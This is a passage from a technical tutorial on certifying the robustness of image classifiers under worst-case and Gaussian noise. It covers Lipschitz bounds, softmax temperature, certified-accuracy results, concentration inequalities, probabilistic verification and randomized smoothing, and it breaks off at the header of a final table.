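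All these certificates depend on L being a true upper bound. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier for GloRo networks and found exploitable errors in the original code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Using orthogonal layers instead of estimated constants avoids the underestimate from power iteration, but rounding error remains. LipNeXt trains in a format that rounds numbers by up to about 0.4%. If rounding raised the constant of each of 32 blocks by that much, their product would rise by about 13%.

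### Choosing a temperature

If the logits are 1-Lipschitz and the temperature T is 1, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the log-odds of any class by at most √2 ≈ 1.41. So if two classes each have a probability of 0.5 before the move, neither can have a probability above s(1.41) ≈ 0.80 after it.

A probability of 0.99 requires log-odds of 4.6, so the softmax temperature T must be at most 1.41/4.6 ≈ 0.31. For inputs 36/255 ≈ 0.14 apart, a radius common in image benchmarks, the highest possible probability at T = 1 is 0.55, and reaching 0.99 requires T ≈ 0.043. The Lipschitz constant of the probabilities is at most 1/(2T), so lowering T raises this bound from 0.5 at T = 1 to 1.6 at T = 0.31 and 11.5 at T = 0.043.

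The rotation layer from the worked example shows the effect at particular inputs.

| T | p_1 at x | Largest drop in p_1 at x, ε = 0.1 | Largest change in p_1 from a tie, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.735 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 0.392 | 0.931 | 0.027 | 0.089 |
| 0.1 | 0.99996 | 0.0001 | 0.304 |

Setting T = 0.392 restores both the original lead of 2.6 between classes 1 and 2 and the original constant for that lead, √2/0.392 = 3.61. A classifier with constant 1 and a low temperature is therefore the same function as one with a larger constant and T = 1. Lowering T makes the probabilities steadier far from the boundary but more sensitive near it. The certified radius is 0.72 at every temperature in the table.

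That changes if the temperature is part of the training loss, because it then affects which weights the network learns. Brau and colleagues give a common form,

t × cross-entropy of softmax((z − m e_y)/t),

where t is the training temperature, m is the margin the network should reach and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. They report that a larger t improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs.

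The temperature t affects how much training focuses on correcting mistakes rather than enlarging margins that are already good. With two classes and m = 0, the loss gradient with respect to the logits is exp(−a/t) times as large for a correctly classified input with margin a as for a misclassified input with margin −a. For a margin of 0.34, this factor is 0.71 at t = 1, so training enlarges good margins nearly as strongly as it corrects mistakes. At t = 0.1 the factor is 0.03, and the gradient comes almost entirely from mistakes.

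A developer can use one temperature to train the network and another to report probabilities. The training temperature sets the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius. The developer can fit the reporting temperature to held-out data so that reported confidence matches observed accuracy.

### Current certified accuracies

*LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, reports the strongest results so far for networks of this kind. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues cites no later image classifier with higher certified accuracy. The noise radii in the table are Euclidean distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

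| Model | Parameters | Dataset | Noise radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
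| BRONet | 86 million | ImageNet | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | ImageNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | ImageNet | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The paper's main claim is a gain of 8 points in certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1. This is measured against a single earlier model about 40 times smaller, so the gain may come more from size than from the new layers. At radius 36/255, the lead over the best earlier model is only half a point if that model is allowed to train on generated images. On CIFAR-10, at nearly equal size and without generated images, the lead over BRONet is 0.6 points at radius 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255.

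The new design makes large models more practical. LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, while BRONet with 86 million took 10.5. Without the shifts, LipNeXt's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%.

No model is best at every radius. On CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, an AOL network from 2022 still had the highest certified accuracy among models trained without generated images, 49.0% against LipNeXt's 45.9%. Its clean accuracy was 71.6%, ten points lower than LipNeXt's. This fits the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy that the training temperature controls, though the two networks also use different layers.

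### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

The standard objection is that these networks are too inaccurate to be useful, particularly on large datasets. On ImageNet, the best clean accuracy in the table is 57.0%, whereas LipsFormer, which enforces its Lipschitz bound only at the start of training, reached 83.5%.

Networks with a known constant lose clean accuracy because they are trained for large margins. The constant itself can't be the cause, since rescaling the logits changes it without changing the predicted class. The two LipNeXt models with 2 billion parameters support this. Both have constant 1 and the same architecture, but the one trained for radius 1 has a clean accuracy 16 points below the one trained for radius 36/255.

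A classifier with 1-Lipschitz logits can be both accurate and certifiably robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and let the logit of each class be minus the distance from x to the nearest input of that class. Each logit is 1-Lipschitz, so the difference between two logits changes by at most twice the noise size. At an input of class i, logit i is 0 and all others are at most −2r. The certified radius is therefore at least r, and accuracy on these inputs is 100%.

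The usual radii are small for photographs. A change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, moves each value by about 0.65 of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. A change of radius 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, moves each value by about the same amount. People would give the same label before and after such a change, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust at these radii should exist.

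A network must also be able to represent this classifier. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with norm-constrained weights can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Their result measures input changes by the largest absolute change in any coordinate, and Brau and colleagues warn that it doesn't transfer directly to the Euclidean norm. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) adds that the proof needs networks of unlimited depth, whereas two layers are enough for the classical approximation theorem.

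Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove a corresponding result for residual networks with ReLU, the family that includes SLL-type layers, in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*. It is unknown whether these theorems extend to functions with several outputs. This matters less for classification, because the construction with distances needs only a separate 1-Lipschitz function for each class.

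The remaining difficulty is learning such a classifier from a limited number of examples. The construction with distances is nearest-neighbour classification on raw pixels, which generalises poorly to new photographs. Larger networks help. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers beyond 64 did not further improve certified accuracy.

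On smaller datasets, enlarging a network without adding data can lower its certified accuracy. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. *LipNeXt* attributes this to overfitting. Adding images from a generative model raised the larger network's certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%, with the Lipschitz constant still fixed at 1. Each added image helps less as the training set grows, though. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

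## Gaussian noise: typical change and worst-case change

The bounds so far cover the worst-case noise vector of a given length. Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction and rarely points in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive, so a bound that holds on average or with high probability can be much smaller.

### The direct route

The simplest approach is to insert the typical length of the noise into a worst-case bound. Let e be the Gaussian noise vector. Its squared length, ‖e‖², is a sum of d squares, each σ² on average, so its mean is dσ². Its standard deviation is only σ²√(2d), so when d is large, the length ‖e‖ is nearly always close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.71σ.

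For CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) and σ = 0.25, the length of the noise vector is about 13.9, give or take 0.18. That is almost 100 times the radius of 36/255 used to test the certified networks in the previous section.

If the logits are 1-Lipschitz, M is at most √2 ≈ 1.41. The log-odds bound then allows the log-odds of a class to move by up to 1.41 × 13.9 ≈ 19.6. A probability of 0.9999 could fall to 0.00003, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

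The component of Gaussian noise along any fixed direction is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever d is. A noise vector of length 13.9 therefore typically moves the image by only about 0.25 along the most damaging direction, whereas the direct route assumes that it moves the image the full 13.9 that way.

### Deviation from the average

For a linear function a·x, the change under noise is a·e, which is normal with standard deviation σ‖a‖. Gaussian concentration extends this to non-linear functions. If a scalar function h has Lipschitz constant M, then

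P(|h(x + e) − E h(x + e)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2M²σ²)),

where P stands for probability and E for the average over the noise. The dimension d doesn't appear. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart prove this inequality in their textbook *Concentration Inequalities* (2013).

To see why d drops out, we can treat the noise e as the sum of n small independent steps, each with standard deviation σ/√n in every coordinate. After each step, we predict the final value of h by averaging over the remaining steps. Averaging can't increase the Lipschitz constant, so this prediction, as a function of the current position, also has a constant of at most M. A small step changes the prediction only through its component along the prediction's gradient, so the change has a standard deviation of at most about Mσ/√n for any d. The prediction starts at E h(x + e) and ends at h(x + e). Its n changes each have mean zero, and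 their total variance is at most M²σ², so large deviations are about as rare as for a normal variable with standard deviation Mσ.

The log-odds of a class have a Lipschitz constant of at most M, so the inequality applies to them. With M = 1.41 and σ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.05 at t = 0.96, so the log-odds stay within 0.96 of their average with probability at least 95%. The direct route allowed a change of up to 19.6. Covering all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once with the same probability only requires raising t to 1.22.

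Bounding the change by the length of the noise vector gives a tighter limit than concentration only in one or two dimensions. In two dimensions, 95% of noise vectors are shorter than 2.45σ, which limits the change they cause to 2.45Mσ. Concentration gives 2.72Mσ in every dimension.

### How much a probability varies

The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, from the same textbook, limits the variance of a function under noise:

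Var h(x + e) ≤ σ² E‖∇h(x + e)‖².

The proof splits h into uncorrelated parts of polynomial degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. If v_k is the variance of the part of degree k, the left-hand side is v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + …, and the right-hand side is v_1 + 2v_2 + 3v_3 + …. The two sides are equal only if h is linear.

The gradient of a probability p_i is p_i(1 − p_i) times the gradient of its log-odds, so its length is at most M p_i(1 − p_i). Hence

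Var p_i(x + e) ≤ M²σ² E[p_i²(1 − p_i)²] ≤ M²σ²/16,

with all probabilities on the right taken at the noisy input. For the CIFAR-10 numbers, the standard deviation of any class probability is at most 0.088. If p_i is above 0.95 at every noisy input, the limit falls to 0.017. A clean probability above 0.95 isn't enough for this, because the average covers the noisy inputs.

In the worked example, with σ = 0.05 and a pairwise constant M of 4.61, the standard deviation of p_1 is at most 4.61 × 0.05/4 ≈ 0.058. The actual standard deviation is about 0.013.

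### The average can differ from the clean prediction

Concentration and the Poincaré inequality bound how far noisy predictions scatter around their average, but not how far that average is from the prediction at the clean input x, which is usually what a user wants to know.

The function h(x) = M‖x − c‖, where c is a fixed point, shows how large this distance can be. It has Lipschitz constant M and equals 0 at c. Adding noise e at c changes the value to M‖e‖, which is close to Mσ√d. With the CIFAR-10 numbers, nearly every noisy value lies within 0.96 of 19.6, consistent with concentration, but far from the clean value of 0. The direct route is almost exact for this function, so no bound on the change from the clean value that uses only M, σ and d can be much smaller than Mσ√d.

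A two-class classifier with log-odds 10 − 1.41‖x − c‖ gives class 1 a probability of 0.99995 at c. Adding Gaussian noise to c lowers the log-odds to about −9.6 and the probability to 0.00007, so the label changes almost every time.

A less artificial example is the classifier from the previous section whose logits are minus the distances to the nearest example of each class. Suppose there are two classes with one example each, 5 apart, and x is the example of class 1, so class 1 leads by 5 without noise. The noise is almost perpendicular to the line between the examples, so by Pythagoras the two distances become about √192 ≈ 13.9 and √(192 + 25) ≈ 14.7. The lead shrinks to about 0.9, and the probability of class 1 falls from 0.993 to 0.71 for nearly every noise vector. The predicted label almost never changes, because the two classes tie on the plane halfway between the examples, 2.5 from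 x, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in that direction.

Running the classifier on noisy copies of the input measures the shift. The average of n independent log-odds, as a function of all n noise vectors together, has a Lipschitz constant of at most M/√n. With 100 copies and the numbers above, the measured average is therefore within 0.096 of the true one with probability at least 95%. Another noisy copy then has log-odds within 1.06 of the measured average with probability at least 90%, which allows for an error in either step. (Some classifiers output an average over noisy copies as their prediction.)

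### When the shift is small

If h is linear, the noise does not shift its average. If h is a linear function plus a remainder with Lipschitz constant η, only the remainder can shift the average, and the direct argument shows that the shift is at most ησ√d. In the CIFAR-10 example with η = 0.01, this limit is 0.14, which is small compared with the scatter of 0.96.

For smooth functions, curvature gives another condition. Expand h to second order around x and average over noise of small variance s. The linear terms average to zero, and so do the products of different coordinates. The squares average to s, which leaves (s/2)Δh. Here Δh is the Laplacian, the sum of the d second derivatives of h, one for each coordinate. As the noise variance grows from 0 to σ², the average of h thus changes at a rate of half the average Laplacian. If |Δh| is at most K everywhere, then

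|E h(x + e) − h(x)| ≤ Kσ²/2.

The dimension now enters through K. If each of the 3,072 second derivatives is 0.01, the Laplacian is 30.7 and the shift is 0.96 for σ = 0.25, as large as the 95% limit on the scatter. Curvatures of opposite sign in different directions cancel, so a strongly curved function can still have a small shift.

In the worked example, the log-odds of class 1 have a Laplacian of about −1.09 at x. Noise with σ = 0.05 lowers their average by about 0.0014, so the clean prediction closely approximates the average here. Individual noisy log-odds vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

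The curvature bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. All the bending happens at the kinks. For example, the function

h(x) = (M/√d)(|x_1| + … + |x_d|)

has Lipschitz constant M, and a network with one hidden ReLU layer can compute it. Its Laplacian is zero away from the kinks, but its average at x = 0 shifts by about 0.8Mσ√d, or 15.6 with the CIFAR-10 numbers. A program that computes the Laplacian by automatic differentiation would report no shift at all.

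### Average stretch and largest stretch

The shift problem disappears for a linear map, so the expected change from the clean output has a simple formula. Let A be a matrix with rows a_i. Entry i of Ae is a_i·e, whose mean square is σ²‖a_i‖². Summing over the rows gives

E‖Ae‖² = σ²‖A‖_F²,

where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The direct route would use the spectral norm and give dσ²‖A‖². The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, and the direct route in effect replaces every one of them with the largest.

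Near x in the worked example, the matrix that maps inputs to logits has rows (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1.5, −1). Its squared Frobenius norm is 9 + 4 + 2.25 + 1 = 16.25. Its squared spectral norm is 11.6, which gives 23.2 when multiplied by the input dimension, d = 2. With σ = 0.05, the root-mean-square change in the logits is 0.20, and the upper bound from the spectral norm is 0.24.

The gap is much wider for images. A linear map from 3,072 inputs to ten logits, with perpendicular rows of length 1, has a spectral norm of 1 and a squared Frobenius norm of 10. At σ = 0.25, the root-mean-square logit change is 0.25 × √10 ≈ 0.79, while the direct route gives 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9. A map to ten logits has at most ten non-zero singular values, so most of the noise has no effect on the output.

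For a non-linear network, the Poincaré inequality gives a similar bound. Applied to each logit and summed, it shows that the expected squared distance of the logits from their average is at most σ² times the average of ‖J‖_F², where J is the Jacobian from input to logits. With C classes and logits of Lipschitz constant L, this is at most σ²CL². But again, this bounds the distance from the average, not from the clean logits.

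### Random noise on trained networks

Whether the shift matters in practice depends on how curved trained classifiers are. For a two-class linear classifier whose boundary is at distance r from x, Gaussian noise crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length r. Gaussian noise changes the label 15% of the time when σ ≈ 0.96r, which gives it a typical length of about 0.96√d × r. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 53 times the distance to the boundary.

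Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor √d also holds, up to constants, for non-linear classifiers whose boundary is flat enough. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. For noise along a single random direction, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 5d times the distance from x to the boundary, or over 15,000 times that distance for CIFAR-10. Some such condition is necessary, because a classifier with log-odds 10 − 1.41‖x − c‖ has a spherical boundary of radius 7.1 around c, and Gaussian noise twice that long crosses it almost every time.

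Their experiments tested a mixture of random and worst-case noise. They chose a random m-dimensional subspace and searched it for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. For a flat boundary, this perturbation should be √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall, or 10 times as long when m = d/100. On 1,000 images per network, the measured lengths averaged 4% above the prediction for two ImageNet networks and 10% above it for a small CIFAR-10 network.

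The tests stopped at m = d/100, so they don't show that the boundaries are flat enough for single random directions. Fawzi and colleagues estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices of one network's boundary, and by that estimate their condition held down to about m = d/1,000. When noise is partly random, an attacker who can choose freely within 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

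Franceschi and colleagues extended the theory to Gaussian noise with different variances in different pixels. They tested VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, on 30,000 images with noise added only to nearly white pixels. For noise that changed the label 15% of the time, the theory predicts that the noise's length is between ½√d and 2√d times the distance to the boundary, or roughly 200 to 800 times. Most measured ratios fell in that range. Images with many white pixels had higher ratios, perhaps because white pixels often belong to the background. The researchers estimated the distance to the boundary with an attack, which can overestimate but not underestimate it, so the true ratios may be higher.

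They also treated rounding as random noise, because storing colours with fewer levels produces errors that behave roughly like independent uniform noise. The theory then predicts that a classifier tolerates coarse rounding. On 8,000 ImageNet images, the predictions were close to the measured limits, and most images kept their label even at 3 bits.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, provides more recent measurements. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept the correct label with an average probability of 96.2% under Gaussian noise of scale 0.03, counting only images that it classified correctly without noise. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 0.0%. The main results don't match the random and worst-case perturbations by Euclidean length, so they can't test the factor √d, but they show that a network can be stable under random noise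 and still have no resistance to attacks.

Stronger noise still reduces accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy multiplied by the probability of keeping the label, which is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both before and after noise is added.

| Training of the ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Label kept at scale 0.03 | Label kept at scale 0.12 | Correct before and after, 0.03 | Correct before and after, 0.12 |
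|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 96.2% | 30.6% | 91.2% | 29.0% |
| On images with Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.2% | 70.5% | 92.6% | 65.8% |
| On images altered by PGD | 83.8% | 99.5% | 91.5% | 83.4% | 76.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks gives stability under random noise "for free", because networks trained this way are the most likely to keep the same label when noise is added. But this measure leaves out images that the network misclassifies before noise is added. At noise scale 0.03, the network trained against PGD attacks classifies fewer images correctly than the ordinary network, and it does better only when the noise is strong.

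### Bounding the probability of a label change

Verification programs can avoid the shift problem by bounding the probability of a label change directly. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from the methods that propagate bounds through a network. For inputs x′ in a given region, these methods can produce a linear lower bound on the lead g of the top class over another class,

g(x′) ≥ a·x′ + c.

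Under Gaussian noise, the right-hand side is a normal variable with mean a·x + c and standard deviation σ‖a‖. It follows that

P(g(x + e) > 0) ≥ Φ((a·x + c)/(σ‖a‖)) − P(x + e leaves the region).

This is a statement about noise around the clean input, with no unknown average. The constant c absorbs the effect of curvature.

*PROVEN* omits the last term for Gaussian noise and presents the result as an approximation. It chooses σ so that each coordinate stays within the region with probability 99.7% (the three-sigma rule), but in high dimensions the probability that all coordinates do so is much lower. With independent noise, it is 12% for the 784 coordinates of an MNIST image and 0.025% for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. Widening the region to 5.1 standard deviations reduces the chance of leaving it to 0.1% for CIFAR-10, but makes the linear bounds looser because they must cover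 a larger region.

The method is rigorous for independent noise that can't exceed a limit ε in any coordinate. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, it certified ε = 0.0556 with probability 99.99%, compared with 0.0316 for the worst case. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the certified ε was only 11% larger than in the worst case. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the MNIST result only from 0.0556 to 0.0582, so loose linear bounds limit ε here, rather than rare noise values.

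In the worked example, the lead of class 1 over class 2 is

z_1 − z_2 = ReLU(3x_1) − 2 ReLU(x_2).

Take stronger noise, with σ = 0.3, so that x_2 often becomes negative and its unit switches off. The first term is never less than 3x_1. For x_2 between −0.7 and 1.1, which is three standard deviations either way, ReLU(x_2) is at most its chord 0.611(x_2 + 0.7). Together these give the lower bound

z_1 − z_2 ≥ 3x_1 − 1.22x_2 − 0.86,

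which is 1.90 at x and has a standard deviation of 0.97 under the noise. It is positive with probability 97.5%. Subtracting the 0.3% chance that x_2 leaves the interval proves that class 1 stays ahead of class 2 at least 97.2% of the time.

| Method, with σ = 0.3 | Probability that class 1 stays ahead of class 2 |
|---|---|
| Noise shorter than the exact radius 0.72 | At least 94.4% |
| Concentration around the average lead of 2.51 | At least 93.2% |
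| Linear lower bound | At least 97.2% |
| Real value | 99.2% |

Concentration does worst because the example has only two inputs, and it also needs to know the average lead. (The noise lowers that average from the clean value of 2.60.)

*Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) avoids the problem of noise leaving the region when it certifies a neural network that serves as a statistical test. It places a limit 4.47 standard deviations wide on each side of the linear bounds for each hidden unit, rather than limiting every input coordinate. The chance that any of the 3,200 units breaks a limit is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is 2.5%. The final linear bound is allowed another 2.5% chance of failure, which leaves a guarantee of 95%. Independent noise in many inputs partly cancels within each unit, so these limits can be much narrower than those derived from a box around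 the input.

Splitting into cases removes the looseness of the chord. If x_2 is negative, its unit is off and the lead is at least 3x_1. Otherwise the unit is on and the lead is at least 3x_1 − 2x_2. The probabilities of a positive lead in the two cases add up to the exact 99.2%. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) automates this for ReLU networks. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each case and repeatedly splits the case with the widest gap between its bounds. It stops when the summed bounds show whether the required probability is reached.

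They tested whether various networks kept the desired lead with probability at least 95% under Gaussian noise, allowing two minutes for each image. On a four-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network, their best version settled 70% of the cases, in 58 seconds on average. Their reimplementation of *PROVEN* settled 17%, in 0.04 seconds. A method that splits the input space instead of the units settled none. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs, splitting the input space settled 92% of the cases, compared with 48% for splitting the units.

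The proof that the method eventually reaches the right answer assumes exact probabilities for the cases. Computing these exactly is slow in high dimensions, so the program estimates them by sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also bounds the probability above and below, by collecting input regions that are certainly safe or certainly unsafe.

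## Averaging the prediction over noise

Under Gaussian noise, a classifier's average prediction can lie far from its prediction at the clean input. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by making the average itself the prediction. It replaces each probability p_i(x) with

q_i(x) = E p_i(x + e),

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The user adds this noise on purpose, and the guarantee covers a further change to the input of Euclidean length at most ε.

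The average changes slowly no matter how steep the base network is, because when x moves by much less than σ, the noisy copies of the new input cover nearly the same region as those of the old one. For example, suppose p_1 jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 along a single coordinate. This step has no Lipschitz constant, but its average is Φ(x/σ), a smooth curve whose slope never exceeds about 0.4/σ.

### A constant that depends only on σ

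The step function is the worst case. For any base network, Φ⁻¹(q_i) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the corresponding guarantee for predicted labels. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, rederived that guarantee from this Lipschitz property.

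The proof starts from Stein's lemma, which gives the slope of q_i in the direction of a unit vector v:

slope = (1/σ²) E[(v·e) p_i(x + e)].

The lemma differentiates the normal density instead of the network, so the network needn't be smooth or even continuous. Now fix the average q and look for the function with values between 0 and 1 that makes the slope largest. It should equal 1 where v·e is largest and 0 everywhere else, which makes it a step across a plane perpendicular to v. The average q determines where the plane lies, and the slope is then

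φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/σ, with φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π).

The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at q is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(q)). By the chain rule, the factors φ cancel and the slope of Φ⁻¹(q_i) is at most 1/σ. Since φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), the slope of q_i itself is at most

1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ,

and it can reach this value only where q_i = 1/2.

When the input moves by at most ε, the new average lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_i) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_i) + ε/σ). For example, if the averaged probability q_i is 0.9, with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 can fall by at most 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, to 0.88. The averaged probability therefore stays at or above Φ(0.88) ≈ 0.81. Using only the largest slope would give a weaker lower bound of 0.74.

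As with the log-odds bound, changing the scale turns a curve that flattens near 0 and 1 into one whose slope has a fixed limit. An averaged probability has a slope of at most 1/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and the user sets this limit by choosing σ. The limit for softmax on the log-odds scale is M, which has to be computed from the network.

The two scales differ for confident predictions. With M = 1.6/σ, both bounds allow the same slope at a probability of 1/2, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.5 needs an input change of at least 2.9σ under the log-odds bound and 2.3σ under the smoothing bound.

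The guarantee does not require a Lipschitz constant for the base network, so it covers networks that the earlier methods cannot handle, including Goodfellow's staircase and transformers with dot-product attention. It applies only to the averaged classifier, and the base network remains as sensitive as before.

In the worked example, smoothing with σ = 0.3 lowers the probability of class 1 at x from 0.923 to about 0.88. For ε = 0.1, the averaged probability can drop by at most 0.08, to 0.80. The log-odds bound allowed a drop of 0.28 with the layer constants and 0.041 with the exact L_f. Smoothing is therefore most useful when no tight Lipschitz constant is available.

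### Certifying the label

The same argument works if each noisy copy casts one vote for its top class. The quantity to average is then 1 when class i wins and 0 otherwise. Let p_A be the vote share of the leading class and p_B that of the runner-up. Moving the input by r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ, so the leading class stays ahead while

r < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

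Lecuyer and colleagues had already used differential privacy to certify an ImageNet classifier by smoothing, but with a smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest possible if only the two vote shares are known. For a two-class linear classifier, Cohen's radius equals the distance to the boundary.

In the worked example with σ = 0.3, class 1 gets about 99.2% of the votes. The certified radius is about 0.72, which closely matches the distance from x to the nearest point where the base network's output is tied, because the boundary is nearly flat within reach of the noise.

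Many programs replace p_B with its upper limit 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This reduces the radius only slightly when one class gets nearly all the votes. But if the top class gets 45% and every other class at most 5%, the simplified formula gives no certified radius, whereas the full formula gives 0.76σ. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) found that this reduction grew with σ on ImageNet, because stronger noise spreads the votes over more classes.

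### Averaged scores and vote shares

A class's vote share over noisy copies of an input can differ from its average softmax probability. Suppose a two-class model gives class 1 a probability of 0.55 on 60% of the copies and 0.05 on the other 40%. Class 1 wins the vote with 60%, but its average probability is 0.35, so class 2 has the higher average.

A large certified radius for the vote is therefore weak evidence of high confidence. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* compared the two for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet images had a large radius and a low softmax score.

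The simple bound on an averaged score uses only the average, so it must also hold for a network whose score jumps between 0 and 1. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* tightens the bound by using the distribution of scores. For each of several thresholds s, it applies the smoothing bound to the share of noisy copies that score at least s, then adds up the results, weighting each by the gap between its threshold and the next lower one.

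For example, suppose that class 1 scores 0.95 on 90% of noisy copies and 0.45 on the rest, which makes an average of 0.9. All copies score at least 0.45, and this share can't fall. The share that scores 0.95 can fall from 0.9 to 0.81, again with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1. The average therefore stays above

0.45 × 1 + (0.95 − 0.45) × 0.81 ≈ 0.86,

compared with 0.81 from the average alone. In the paper's experiments, this method certified clearly more images than the simple bound at a radius of 0.25.

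The guarantee limits how much the averaged score can change, but it doesn't make the score well calibrated. A network that is overconfident on noisy images remains overconfident after averaging.

### The cost of sampling

No one can compute these averages exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate them from random noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the leading class and then 100,000 new ones to find a lower confidence bound on its vote share. With their settings, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of false certificates over 10,000 test images is at most ten.

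*Position* (2025) gives the general form of the certificate, which uses a lower confidence bound on the leading class's probability and an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's.

Even if every copy votes for the same class, the program can't conclude that the true share is 1. With n copies and an error probability of α, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which limits the radius to σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 this gives:

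| Noisy copies | Lower bound if all agree | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million multiplies the work by ten but increases the largest radius by only 14%.

Limits computed from averaged scores must also allow for sampling error. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the limits of 0.86 and 0.81 in the last example fall to about 0.84 and 0.80.

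On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies of each image, their ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, though it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced the abstention rate to 1%.

An attacker can also exploit abstention. Changing the input by slightly less than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the program will then often decline to answer. The certificate guarantees that the exact vote keeps the same winner, but not that a small sample will identify it.

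### Choosing the noise level

A larger σ allows larger certified radii but makes the classes harder to tell apart. An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, far greater than the certified radii. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base network on noisy images. Their results with a ResNet-50 show the trade-off.

| σ | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Largest possible radius |
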